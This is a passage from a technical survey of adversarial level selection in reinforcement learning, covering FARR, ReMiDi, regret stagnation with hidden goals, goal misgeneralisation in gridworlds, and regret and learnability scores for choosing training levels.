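To find such mixtures, Lanier and colleagues used Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a method for two-player games that builds up a collection of strategies for each side. For FARR, one side's strategies are trained policies and the other's are levels. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program estimates the return of every policy in the collection on every level in the collection. It enters C in place of the return if the level appears infeasible.
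2. It treats the resulting table as a small game and computes an equilibrium, which gives each policy and each level a probability.
3. It trains a new policy against the adversary's current mixture of levels.
4. It draws new levels at random, three per round in these experiments.
5. For each new level, it trains a separate policy, the evaluator, on that level alone. The evaluator's return stands in for the unknown B(θ) and decides whether the level counts as feasible.
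6. It adds the new policy and the new levels to the collections and starts again.

The result is a mixture of policies, and the agent draws one at the start of each episode. Solving the small game takes about a second, so nearly all the computation goes into training.

They also tried self-play, in which the agent, adversary and evaluator learn continuously and together, as in PAIRED. In Lava World, self-play did not converge for either FARR or regret. The policies cycled, and the worst-case return on safe goals never rose above −9. They therefore used PSRO for FARR, regret and worst-case training in the main experiments, so that the comparison was between objectives rather than training procedures, although random training needed only a single policy.

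The adversary in PSRO does not learn to design levels, so hard levels enter the collection only if they are drawn at random. Random draws are enough with 24 goal cells, but in a maze with 50 movable blocks, three draws per round would cover only a tiny fraction of Θ. Lanier and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation.

### Three robots under random pushes

The larger experiments used three standard simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah and Walker2D. At every step, a random horizontal force between −100 and 100 pushed the robot's torso. The adversary set the shape of the force's distribution by choosing two numbers, α and β, between 0 and 10. When both are 10, most pushes are fairly weak and come equally from both sides. When α is 10 and β is close to 0, the robot gets a nearly constant push of almost full strength from one side, and hardly any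 policy can earn a reward.

The team set three thresholds for each robot and compared the methods by the agent's lowest average return on any feasible setting. FARR produced robust agents throughout, and worst-case training failed throughout. The other two methods kept up in a few cases:

| Robot | Threshold λ | Did random or regret training also give a robust agent? |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −1000 | no |
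| HalfCheetah | 0 | no |
| HalfCheetah | 1000 | regret only |
| Hopper | 200 | no |
| Hopper | 400 | no |
| Hopper | 600 | both |
| Walker2D | 200 | no |
| Walker2D | 400 | no |
| Walker2D | 600 | no |

The exceptions all occur at the highest threshold for the robot. A high threshold leaves only the gentler pushes in the feasible set, so an agent needs less specialised training to do well on all of them. Random and regret training do not account for λ, and their agents were good enough only where the feasible set happened to suit them.

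In worst-case training, the adversary ended up choosing the strongest pushes available, which were outside every feasible set in the study. FARR's adversary ended up with a mix of settings well inside the feasible set and settings at its edge, where the task is as hard as the threshold allows.

### What happens when λ is wrong

The designer sets λ, and FARR cannot correct it. Lanier and colleagues concede that adjusting the adversary's limits by hand may be better if nobody knows what return is achievable after deployment and the environment has few free parameters. With many parameters, searching over the single number λ may still be easier than searching over all the limits.

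Their experiments do not measure how much harm an error in λ does, because the same threshold defined both the training and the test levels. But it follows from the definitions that if λ is too low, impossible tasks return to the feasible set, and the adversary will pick them because they are the hardest. In Lava World, an agent can always get −20 by staying out of the lava. With λ = −20, every level is therefore feasible, the penalty never applies, and FARR becomes ordinary worst-case training, in which the agent jumps. In the cabinet game, λ = 0 has the same effect, because an agent that does nothing at the locked cabinet earns 0.

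Setting λ too high causes harm more gradually. Any level that meets a high threshold also meets a lower one, so raising λ only removes levels, starting with the hardest. The agent has no guarantee on the removed levels. In Lava World, λ = −2 would limit training to goals within three steps of the start. If λ is higher than the best return on any level, the adversary receives the penalty C whichever level it chooses, so its objective doesn't favour any level and the agent's training mixture is arbitrary.

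A designer who is unsure where to set the threshold therefore has reason to set it high, if a narrower guarantee is acceptable. But a single threshold can be too high for some levels and too low for others. In a large maze, a return of 0.3 may be the best any policy can get, while in a small one it may mean the agent took three wrong turns.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed threshold with a relative one that applies at every state. Let N be the best return available from a state and action without interference, and W the best available under the strongest interference. The adversary may interfere only so far that some policy can still get

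W + α(N − W),

where α is a fraction that the designer chooses. If N is 100, W is 0 and α is 0.3, a return of 30 has to remain possible. This lets the adversary push hard on open ground, where the agent can recover, and forces it to be gentle on a narrow bridge that the agent must cross. In a small gridworld, an agent planning against the unrestricted adversary avoided the path to the goal altogether, while one planning with α = 0.3 reached it.

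In larger problems, a neural network estimates how strong the interference can be in each situation. Agents trained with intermediate values of α withstood a wider range of disturbances than agents trained at a fixed or randomly chosen strength. The designer still has to choose α, and the method assumes that the disturbance can be made weaker, which is not true of a locked cabinet or a walled-in goal.

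### The cost of evaluators and their mistakes

FARR needs a complete training run for each level it evaluates. In the robot experiments, each run took six or seven million steps, and each round trained one new policy for the agent and three evaluators. For HalfCheetah, each round used 21 million steps to judge levels and 7 million to train the agent. An experiment took about 72 hours for one of the robots and between 8 and 24 hours in Lava World. The regret method in the same study used the same evaluators, so FARR needed no more computation than that version of regret training. It needs far more computation than the replay methods, which score a level from the agent's own episodes.

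An evaluator's return also tends to underestimate B(θ), because a trained policy can easily do worse than the best policy but can't do better, except by luck in the test episodes. Evaluators therefore tend to err by calling feasible levels infeasible. Suppose the best return on a Hopper level is 500 and the threshold is 400, but the evaluator reaches only 350. The program assigns a penalty of one million, the adversary drops the level, and the agent trains without it. This mistake is most likely on hard levels near the edge of the feasible set, which usually determine an agent's worst-case return.

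Training each evaluator for longer reduces these mistakes but leaves less computation for other levels. It may not always be enough, because each evaluator starts untrained and trains on only one level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that some tasks are hard to learn without practice on easier ones first. The agent gets such practice, so it may become able to do a level that the evaluator failed. A remedy that takes little computation would be to count a level as feasible as soon as any policy, including the agent's own, reaches the threshold on it.

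Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a method by So and colleagues, builds on that observation. Its tasks require a system to stay safe; for instance, a car must not hit other cars. The simulations contain no randomness, so one safe run proves that a level is feasible, while an unsafe run may only reflect a poor policy. The method stores every level on which the agent has ever been safe and returns to those where it now does badly. FARR drops levels that look infeasible, but Feasibility-Guided Exploration takes 88% of its draws from them, in case some are merely difficult.

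Agents trained with Feasibility-Guided Exploration stayed safe on over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than those of the best earlier method. On a hopping robot that had to avoid falling through a gap between two platforms, neither FARR nor the other methods in the comparison concentrated enough training on the gap. However, So and colleagues gave each FARR evaluator only 50,000 steps, less than a hundredth of what Lanier and colleagues used for their robots. The tasks were different, but undertrained evaluators may explain some of FARR's poor results. Unlike FARR, Feasibility-Guided Exploration is restricted to deterministic environments, because in a random one a single safe run may be luck and doesn't prove that the task is feasible.

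### Manual limits and zero rewards in recent work

Much of the work on adversarial disturbances still sets limits by hand, which FARR was meant to make unnecessary. *UACER* (2025) trains simulated robots against an adversary that pushes them, and tunes the maximum force for each robot so that learning does not collapse. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) does the same in its most sensitive environments. Tuning one force limit for each of a few robots is probably less work than training an evaluator for every setting.

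A rule closer to FARR's appears in self-play for language models, where one model, the proposer, writes tasks and another, the solver, attempts them. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward of 1 minus the solve rate, which the proposer gets only if the solver succeeds in some attempts and fails in others. Tasks that the solver always completes earn 0, as do impossible ones, and any other task earns more. A reward of 0 is therefore enough to discourage impossible tasks, as C is in FARR.

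Using the solver's own attempts instead of an evaluator to judge feasibility avoids a great deal of training but makes the judgement cruder. *Explorer-Zero* (2026), for example, estimates the solve rate from eight attempts. A solver that completes a task once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of failing all eight, and the estimate would then be the same as for an impossible task.

For some tasks, feasibility can be checked directly. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes mathematical optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest plan that meets a list of constraints. It gets no reward unless conventional software can read the problem and solve it to optimality. The software can detect when no plan meets all the constraints, so the check doesn't depend on how well a model has been trained.

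These systems withhold a reward where FARR imposes a penalty, and the difference can matter when the adversary learns. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer writes questions that the solver answers by searching for information. The proposer normally gets 0 for an invalid or malformed question. When the researchers tried a negative reward instead, the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The researchers think the penalties kept pushing the proposer away from its current behaviour, including the behaviour that had produced valid questions. The solver's reward rose during the failed run, but only because it was training repeatedly on a small stock of old questions. FARR's penalty of a million did not cause this problem because its adversary draws levels at random and learns nothing from the penalty.

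## Goals the agent cannot see

FARR's penalty removes levels on which no policy can do well, but not levels that are easy for agents that know where the goal is while other agents have to guess. The two look-alike T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues are an example. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns −1. A policy made for either maze earns 1 in that maze, so both mazes are feasible for any threshold λ up to 1.

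### Why guessing leaves a regret of 1

The agent can't tell the two mazes apart, so it must turn left with the same probability q in both.

| | Goal on the left | Goal on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Best return | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's expected return | 2q − 1 | 1 − 2q |
| Regret | 2 − 2q | 2q |

The two regrets always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. It is exactly 1 when the agent tosses a fair coin. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in one maze and 2 in the other.

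An exact formula for this loss, for choices between two actions, comes from Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*. Let δ be the cost of one action minus the cost of the other in a given hidden state. Averaging over the hidden states that fit what the agent has observed,

irreducible regret = ½ × (average of |δ| − |average of δ|).

In the T-mazes, the wrong arm yields 2 less reward than the correct one, so δ is −2 in one maze and 2 in the other. If the mazes are equally likely, the formula gives ½ × (2 − 0) = 1. If the goal is on the left nine times out of ten, it gives ½ × (2 − 1.6) = 0.2, which is the average loss of an agent that always turns left and is wrong in one episode out of ten. A regret adversary mixes the two mazes equally, which maximizes the irreducible regret.

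The formula gives 0 if the same action is at least as good as every other action in every possible state, even if the agent lacks a lot of information. For example, if two mazes look alike and differ only in some distant walls, and the best first move is left in both, the agent loses nothing on that move by confusing them.

### How regret training gets stuck

Beukman and colleagues put the T-mazes in the same set of levels as ordinary mazes. In an ordinary maze, an agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so its regret is at most 0.9, even if it never solves one.

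Early in training the agent may prefer one arm. If it turns left 80% of the time, its regret is 1.6 when the goal is on the right, so the adversary picks that maze and the agent learns to turn right more often. This continues until the agent turns each way half the time. Its regret is then 1 in both T-mazes, which further training cannot reduce, and at most 0.9 in every other maze. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the two T-mazes equally often, and the agent gets no practice on ordinary mazes.

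Under minimax regret, a policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze is no better than one that tosses a coin in the T-mazes and solves no ordinary mazes, because both have a worst-case regret of 1. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

A regret adversary can also stop favouring levels the agent could still learn from later in training. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a level with returns between 0 and 1 on which the agent can't get past 0.7, so its regret stays at 0.3. The adversary would still choose other levels while the agent's regret on them is above 0.3, but would stop favouring them once it falls below that.

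An adversary that maximises regret avoids unsolvable levels but not levels whose goal the agent cannot see, because B(θ) for these levels is the return of a policy that happens to go the right way. Learnability scores have the same weakness. They are highest for levels that the agent solves about half the time, and an agent can do that in a T-maze by guessing.

### The refined game

The remedy of Beukman and colleagues keeps minimax regret but plays the game again on the levels that the adversary has neglected. The agent and the adversary first reach an equilibrium of the ordinary game. Call the agent's policy π and the levels that the adversary chooses with positive probability Θ′. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The refined game has these rules:

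- The adversary may choose only levels outside Θ′, and its payoff is still the agent's regret.
- After any trajectory that could occur when π plays a level in Θ′, the agent must act exactly as π does.
- After any other trajectory, the agent may act as it likes.

In the example, Θ′ contains the two T-mazes. The agent must keep tossing its coin in those mazes, and the adversary must choose ordinary ones. If the ordinary mazes look different from the T-mazes from the start, the agent can learn them. The newly chosen levels then join Θ′, and the game repeats until the adversary has chosen every level. Beukman and colleagues call the final policy a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy.

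One round of refinement provably leaves the agent's regret on Θ′ unchanged, because its behaviour there stays the same. On the remaining levels, the agent could always keep using π, so its equilibrium policy can't have a higher worst-case regret than π. Repeating the argument for each round shows that the final policy still minimises worst-case regret over all of Θ.

This doesn't guarantee the lowest possible regret on the remaining levels. If an ordinary maze looked just like a T-maze up to the first junction, the agent would have to choose at random there too, even if only one direction led to the goal.

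Beukman and colleagues use a bet to show why an agent should not simply minimise worst-case regret afresh after every observation. There are two levels, A and B. The agent sees a signal that identifies the correct level 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which level it is in. Following the signal earns $98 on average in either level, and a policy that knew the level would earn $100, so the regret is $2. But minimax regret assigns no probabilities to levels, so an agent that applies the rule only after seeing the signal still treats both levels as possible. It bets by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of $100. The refined game avoids this by changing behaviour only after trajectories that earlier rounds never produced.

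Another theorem shows that after every trajectory the final policy can produce, the policy's action is the best one under some set of probabilities over the levels, and that these probabilities are updated by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The theorem holds even if the agent never computes them.

### ReMiDi step by step

The training algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), builds on Prioritized Level Replay. The version in the experiments works as follows:

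1. The program runs ordinary replay training for a fixed period, 1,000 rounds in the maze experiments, and stores the levels with the highest regret. It then assumes that training has settled, because there is no easy way to check for an equilibrium.
2. It opens a new, empty store.
3. It draws random levels and lets the agent play them. For each one, it repeats the agent's actions on every level in the earlier stores and compares the observations.
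4. It discards the new level if the observations match those from an earlier level for the whole episode. Otherwise the level can enter the new store if its regret is high enough.
5. It trains the agent on the new store, but only on those parts of each episode that differ from every earlier level.
6. After another fixed period it opens another store and returns to step 3, up to a set number of stores.

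The maze experiments used four stores, and the other experiments used two. In theory, the process could need as many rounds as there are levels. Each round also has its own policy in theory, but the program trains a single neural network throughout. Training on ordinary mazes can therefore still change what the agent does in T-mazes, even though step 5 is meant to prevent this.

### Four tests with hidden answers

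Beukman and colleagues' smallest test had six levels, each with a single choice between two actions. When each level had its own observation, ordinary regret training reached zero regret on all six. They then grouped the levels into three pairs, so that the two levels in a pair looked the same but had opposite correct answers. In one pair, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the lowest possible worst-case regret was 1. In each of the other pairs, the gain or loss was 0.7 in one level and 0.1 in the other. The best policy for these pairs picks the correct answer for the 0.7 level seven times in eight, for a worst-case regret of 0.175. Regret training reached a regret of 1 on the first pair and then stopped training on the other two, which left their regret above the lowest possible. ReMiDi reached the lowest possible regret on every pair.

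The larger tests compared ReMiDi with worst-case training and with replay training that used exact or near-exact regret. In the maze test, each randomly drawn level had a 50% chance of being a T-maze with an invisible goal, and the rest were ordinary mazes with 25 wall blocks. The replay agent soon trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on unfamiliar ordinary mazes. ReMiDi moved on from the T-mazes after its first buffer of levels and solved more of the test mazes.

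In another version, half of the levels were ordinary mazes in which the agent saw nothing because every observation consisted of zeros. Replay again trained almost entirely on these levels. ReMiDi did better on test mazes that the agent could see, but the replay agent still solved many of them, so it must have learned something useful about getting through a maze from practicing without sight. An agent does not learn this from T-mazes, because the episode ends after one move.

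The lever game has 64 levers, one of which is correct. When the observation identifies the correct lever, pulling it earns 1 and pulling any other earns −1. When it doesn't, the rewards are 10 and −10, so a random guess earns about −9.7 on average, a regret of about 19.7. Regret is at most 2 on levels where the answer is visible, so an adversary that maximizes regret would choose the hidden-answer levels instead. ReMiDi and the replay agent both solved about 1.6% of the hidden-answer levels, the same rate as guessing. On the visible-answer levels, ReMiDi was always right, while the replay agent in effect pulled levers at random.

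The last test used four simulated robots. On some levels the robot had to walk forward while a disturbance scaled its movements up or down. On the others it had to take one particular action that it couldn't observe, for a reward of 10,000 if right and −10,000 if wrong. Afterwards Beukman and colleagues measured how well the robots walked without disturbances, over episodes of 100 steps:

| Robot | Replay with regret | Worst-case training | ReMiDi |
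|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| HalfCheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Each figure is a mean over ten training runs. The gaps are large for every robot, but the stakes on the guessing levels were so high that the other two methods were almost certain to neglect walking.

### How common the problem is

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these tests to have a lot of irreducible regret. Stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Sometimes one policy can do well on every level, so there is no irreducible regret to cause stagnation.

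Poor estimates of regret can also hide the problem. A second agent that can't see the goal either will average 0 in the T-mazes, so comparing the two agents' average returns gives a regret of 0, and the adversary stops favoring these mazes. PAIRED uses the second agent's best episode in the comparison instead, so a single lucky guess brings the estimate back to about 1. Better estimates of regret may therefore make stagnation more frequent.

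ReMiDi must also determine which trajectories are possible on the levels it has already stored. Beukman and colleagues could check this by replaying the agent's actions, because their environments were deterministic once the level was set. In a random environment, the same actions can produce different observations on the same level. For that case, they suggest either treating the random seed as part of the level or training a model to estimate how probable a trajectory is, but they tested neither.

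The guarantees for ReMiDi, like those for PAIRED, apply only if training reaches an equilibrium. Monette and colleagues developed a method that provably converges, though only to a point where neither the agent nor the adversary can gain much by a small change. The adversary learns a probability for each level in a fixed list and gets a bonus for spreading its choices. It also learns much faster than the agent. The proof also requires every level to keep at least a small probability, so ordinary mazes would never vanish from training, but T-mazes could still take up most of it. A practical version that relaxes some of the assumptions beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

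### A hidden state the agent can search for

An agent in a T-maze has to commit to an arm before it learns anything. In Battleship, the agent tries to sink every enemy ship in as few shots as possible. It can't see the ships either, but each shot reveals whether it missed, hit or sank one. *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) uses the game to study an adversary that chooses the hidden starting state once and can't interfere afterwards.

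The adversary's strategy is a probability distribution over ship layouts. Ahuja proves that this game has a well-defined value, meaning that when both sides use randomised strategies, it makes no difference whether the agent or the adversary commits first. The proof relies on there being finitely many layouts and possible game histories.

The adversary in Battleship minimises the agent's return. In a maze, this objective would lead it to impossible levels, but every Battleship layout is feasible because an agent that keeps firing must eventually sink every ship. A player who knew the layout would always need the same number of shots, one for each cell that a ship occupies. The best possible return is therefore the same on all layouts, so an adversary that maximises regret would make the same choices as one that minimises return.

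Ahuja trained agents on three mixtures of layouts and tested them on uniformly drawn layouts and on ones with the ships spread far apart:

| Training layouts | Shots needed, uniform | Shots needed, spread out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform only | 90.0 | 100.3 | 10.3 |
| Fixed mixture | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.1 |
| Alternating between uniform and harder layouts | 93.3 | 84.4 | −8.9 |

Practice on harder layouts helped a good deal on spread-out ships, but agents needed one to three more shots on uniform ones. The 100.3 figure can't be quite right, because Ahuja reports a mean of 100.0 for the worst tenth of games with the same agents and layouts, and the worst tenth can't be better than the average. The size of the improvement on spread-out ships is therefore uncertain. All the trained agents also played much worse than the best hand-written search programs.

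The hard layouts in this comparison came from hand-written rules. When Ahuja trained an adversary to find hard layouts, its layouts were harder than uniformly sampled ones in only five of nine rounds, and never by much more than three shots. A perfect adversary would do at least as well as uniform sampling, because it could choose the uniform distribution. Ahuja attributes the shortfall to too little training. With four times as much training, the adversary's layouts went from easier than uniform ones to slightly harder, but that result comes from one round of one run.

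### When the training levels fit more than one goal

An agent can see everything in a level and still learn the wrong goal if that goal earns the same reward as the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that has learned to go to that corner does as well in those mazes as one that has learned to go to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere after deployment, the mouse that learned to go to the corner still finds its way there skilfully, but the corner is empty. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and the unintended goal a proxy goal.

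The theory calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It calls a level C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the best possible. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and assume all other levels are non-distinguishing.

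Training on a fixed mixture of levels aims to maximise average return, but in practice it only gets within some ε of the maximum. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy goal loses more than C of the true return in levels where the two goals conflict. These levels make up a share α of training and a share β of deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, some policy gets within ε of the maximum in training and still pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, where it loses more than βC of the true return on average. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If the cheese is always away from the corner after deployment and C is 0.5, the mouse then loses more than 0.5. The theorem shows that training can end with such a policy, but it doesn't show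 that it will.

Minimax regret training seeks the policy with the lowest worst-case regret across levels. An agent that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every level, however rare, and so has an expected regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels after deployment. This result assumes that the designer can train on levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and that the reward is correct on those levels. If the reward is wrong in some rare situation, an adversary that picks high-regret levels may train the agent more on the mistaken behavior.

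Hidden goals weaken this guarantee. For partially observable environments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to add to ε the difference between the lowest achievable worst-case regret over all levels and the lowest average regret achievable on the levels met after deployment. In Beukman and colleagues' example, the first quantity is 1 because of the T-mazes, and the second is 0 if the agent meets only ordinary mazes that one policy can solve. The agent's return may then fall 1 below the best possible return, which is 0.9 in those mazes, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest repairing it with a refinement like Beukman and colleagues'.

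### Cheese, dishes and keys

They tested the theory in three gridworlds of 13 by 13 cells, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Random training generalised correctly only above a certain share:

| Gridworld | Most training levels | Rare training levels, and all test levels | Share of rare levels that random training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
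| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

In the last gridworld, each chest takes one key, and only chests earn a reward. When chests are plentiful, an agent that has learned to collect keys for their own sake does nearly as well as one that collects them only to open chests, but when keys are plentiful, it wastes time on keys it can't use. The agents that failed the tests did well on the usual levels, and in the test mazes they went to the corner, went to the dish or hoarded keys, so their failures were not simply due to incompetence.

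Regret training usually needed fewer of the rare levels than random training did, because it picked them out and repeated them. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, every regret method produced agents that went to the cheese, while random training did not. The strongest method combined ACCEL, which edits stored levels, with regret computed from the exact best return. It generalised well in all three gridworlds at every non-zero share of rare levels tested.

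In some random mazes, the cheese was walled off. The regret methods quickly dropped these mazes from their stores. Worst-case training produced no agent that was competent on any kind of level, which fits its adversary's tendency to choose mazes where no agent can reach the cheese.

The regret methods still fell short of the theorem's guarantee, which holds however rare the distinguishing levels are. Replay can't repeat a level that was never drawn, so every method except the strongest began to fail once these levels were rare enough. When ACCEL's edits could move the cheese anywhere, it generalised correctly even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. But the designer has to include the right kind of edit without knowing which proxy goal the agent might learn. Some trained agents also failed to fetch the cheese in particular cells, though they managed it elsewhere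 in the same maze.

The clearest failure came in keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random training. The estimate treats the agent's highest return so far on a level as the best possible. With only three chests among the walls, an agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so the estimate is too low and the level appears to offer little room for improvement. The adversary then neglects the levels that would correct the agent's goal, and ACCEL fills its store with edited copies of the wrong ones. When the program instead calculated the best return by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, ACCEL trained agents that went for the chests.

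## Estimating whether a level can be solved

In a plain maze, a program can check solvability by spreading outward from the agent's cell until it reaches the goal or runs out of open cells. Few environments allow such a simple check. If there are locked doors, or boxes that the agent has to push, the program has to search over whole plans, which can be as hard as the task itself. When Rutherford and colleagues put four robots on one map, they checked only that each robot individually had a path, which doesn't guarantee that all four can get past one another. Maths problems have no map, so this kind of check can't be used on them.

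For most levels, training programs estimate whether the level can be solved from the results of an agent's attempts. PAIRED uses a second agent and FARR trains an evaluator for each level, but replay methods have only the episodes of the agent being trained.

### Three substitutes for regret

Replay methods use a value function V(s), a neural network's estimate of the return the agent will collect from state s onward. In the formulas below, r_t is the reward after step t, and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight distant steps get.

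Positive value loss measures by how much the agent does better than V predicted, counting any shortfall as 0. The surprise at step t is δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), and the score is

average over t of max(0, δ_t + γw·δ_{t+1} + (γw)²·δ_{t+2} + …).

On an unsolvable level where only reaching the goal earns a reward, every r_t is 0. If V is also 0, the score is 0. If V is too high and w is 1, the sum from step t reduces to −V(s_t), which the formula replaces with 0 because it is negative. If w is below 1, an early rise in V can outweigh the later fall and leave a small positive score.

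Maximum Monte Carlo return uses the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, R_max:

average over t of (R_max − V(s_t)).

On an unsolvable level R_max stays at 0, so the score is 0 if V is accurate and negative if V is too high.

Mead and colleagues argue that both scores overlook the hardest levels, which seldom produce a pleasant surprise or a high return. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, is high when the agent was well placed and then lost its chance. Let

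Y_t(n) = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1)·r_{t+n−1} + γ^n·V(s_{t+n}).

This is the return from step t if the agent takes its next n steps as it actually did and then does as well as V expects. In a deterministic environment with an accurate V, each of these returns is achievable, so the largest is at most the best possible return. The score at step t is a weighted average, with weights (1 − w)w^n, of

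max(Y_t(0), …, Y_t(n)) − Y_t(n),

and the level's score is the average over all steps.

Suppose the agent sees a goal behind a wall with no way in. V starts at 0.2, rises to 0.6 when the goal comes into view and drops to 0.1 when the agent finds no entrance. The episode then ends without a reward. With γ = 1 and w very close to 1, the scores are:

| Measure | Score on this unsolvable level |
|---|---|
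| True regret | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo return | −0.3 |
| Maximised negative advantage, uncorrected | 0.43 |

The two older scores avoid this level, but they tend to favour levels the agent has already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues compared scores with solve rates on 2,500 levels for a simulated robot. Maximum Monte Carlo return rose slightly with the solve rate and did not pick out the levels the robot solved only sometimes. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that V is the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't estimate its future return well.

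*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) argues that positive value loss captures only the part of regret that comes from errors in V. It adds a term for how badly a second network predicts the next state, and another for how much training on one level helps on others. In mazes, the mean solve rate of TRACED agents was 22% higher in relative terms than that of ACCEL agents after the same number of updates, with 6% more computing time. But a network can mispredict what lies around a corner whether or not the goal is reachable, so the prediction term can give an unsolvable level a positive score.

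### The never-solved rule

Mead and colleagues correct their own score with a simple rule: if the agent has never solved a level, the level's score is 0. This removes the 0.43 in the example. It also removes any solvable level on which the agent has only been unlucky. If the agent solves a level with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n:

| Solve rate p | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
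|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 73% | 53% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

If an agent solves a level on 2% of attempts, 64 attempts will all fail about 27% of the time, and the program will then treat a solvable level as impossible.

If an agent fails a level n times without solving it, the statistical "rule of three" gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on its solve rate. The bound comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for the solve rate p. It is about 4.7% after 64 failures and 1% after 300, and it never reaches 0. Even a solve rate of exactly 0 for the current policy wouldn't show that the level is unsolvable, since a policy that hasn't learned to use keys fails every level that needs one.

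These mistakes would matter less if the agent kept returning to unsolved levels, as it does in So and colleagues' Feasibility-Guided Exploration. In replay, a level that scores 0 is unlikely to stay in the store, so the agent may not see it again unless the generator draws it or a similar level.

Mead and colleagues compared the scores in ordinary mazes, in mazes with a key and a locked door, and in a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage spots. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box is enough to spoil one. The average solve rates on hand-designed test levels were:

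| Training method | Mazes | Mazes with keys | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Replay, positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Replay, maximised negative advantage | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| ACCEL, maximised negative advantage | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

The new score was best in both kinds of maze but lost its advantage in Sokoban. Mead and colleagues think this is because many of the solvable Sokoban levels are already difficult, so favoring difficult levels helps less. ACCEL also suits Sokoban because it can add or remove one box at a time, gradually making puzzles harder.

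### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues stopped estimating regret and instead scored levels by p(1 − p), which they call learnability. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, giving the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent solves a level half the time. It is 0 for a mastered level (p = 1) and for an unsolvable one (p = 0), so a program can avoid both without estimating the best possible return.

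By default, their method plays 5,000 random levels after every 50 updates, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the training levels from these and half at random. Its agents outperformed agents trained with regret-based methods in four kinds of environment, mainly on the levels that were hardest for each agent. For a single robot, all the methods had similar average solve rates on random solvable levels.

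Later results are mixed. In the Sokoban experiment, selecting random levels by learnability gave a solve rate of only 0.02. When the agent solves almost none of the sampled levels, the method has few to choose from, and half of the training still uses unselected random levels, most of which are impossible.

Monette and colleagues extended learnability to environments with more than two possible returns. They multiplied the standard deviation of returns by a factor that favours levels with a typical average return, because variance alone would also favour some levels where the agent did very badly. Their largest improvement came from learnability, in a family of gridworlds with changing rules. In ordinary mazes, where they could compute true regret, selecting levels by regret produced the most robust agents.

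In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) had a language model write new levels for the survival game Craftax by modifying earlier ones. When they chose the earlier levels at random instead of by learnability, the agent's mean return fell only from 48.6 to 46.4, but its success rate against one late-game enemy fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. They also warn that a level whose outcome depends on chance can stay near p = 0.5 forever, so the program will keep choosing it even though the agent learns nothing there. They suggest tracking whether the solve rate is changing, which should also identify the T-mazes with hidden goals.

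### When a language model fails every attempt

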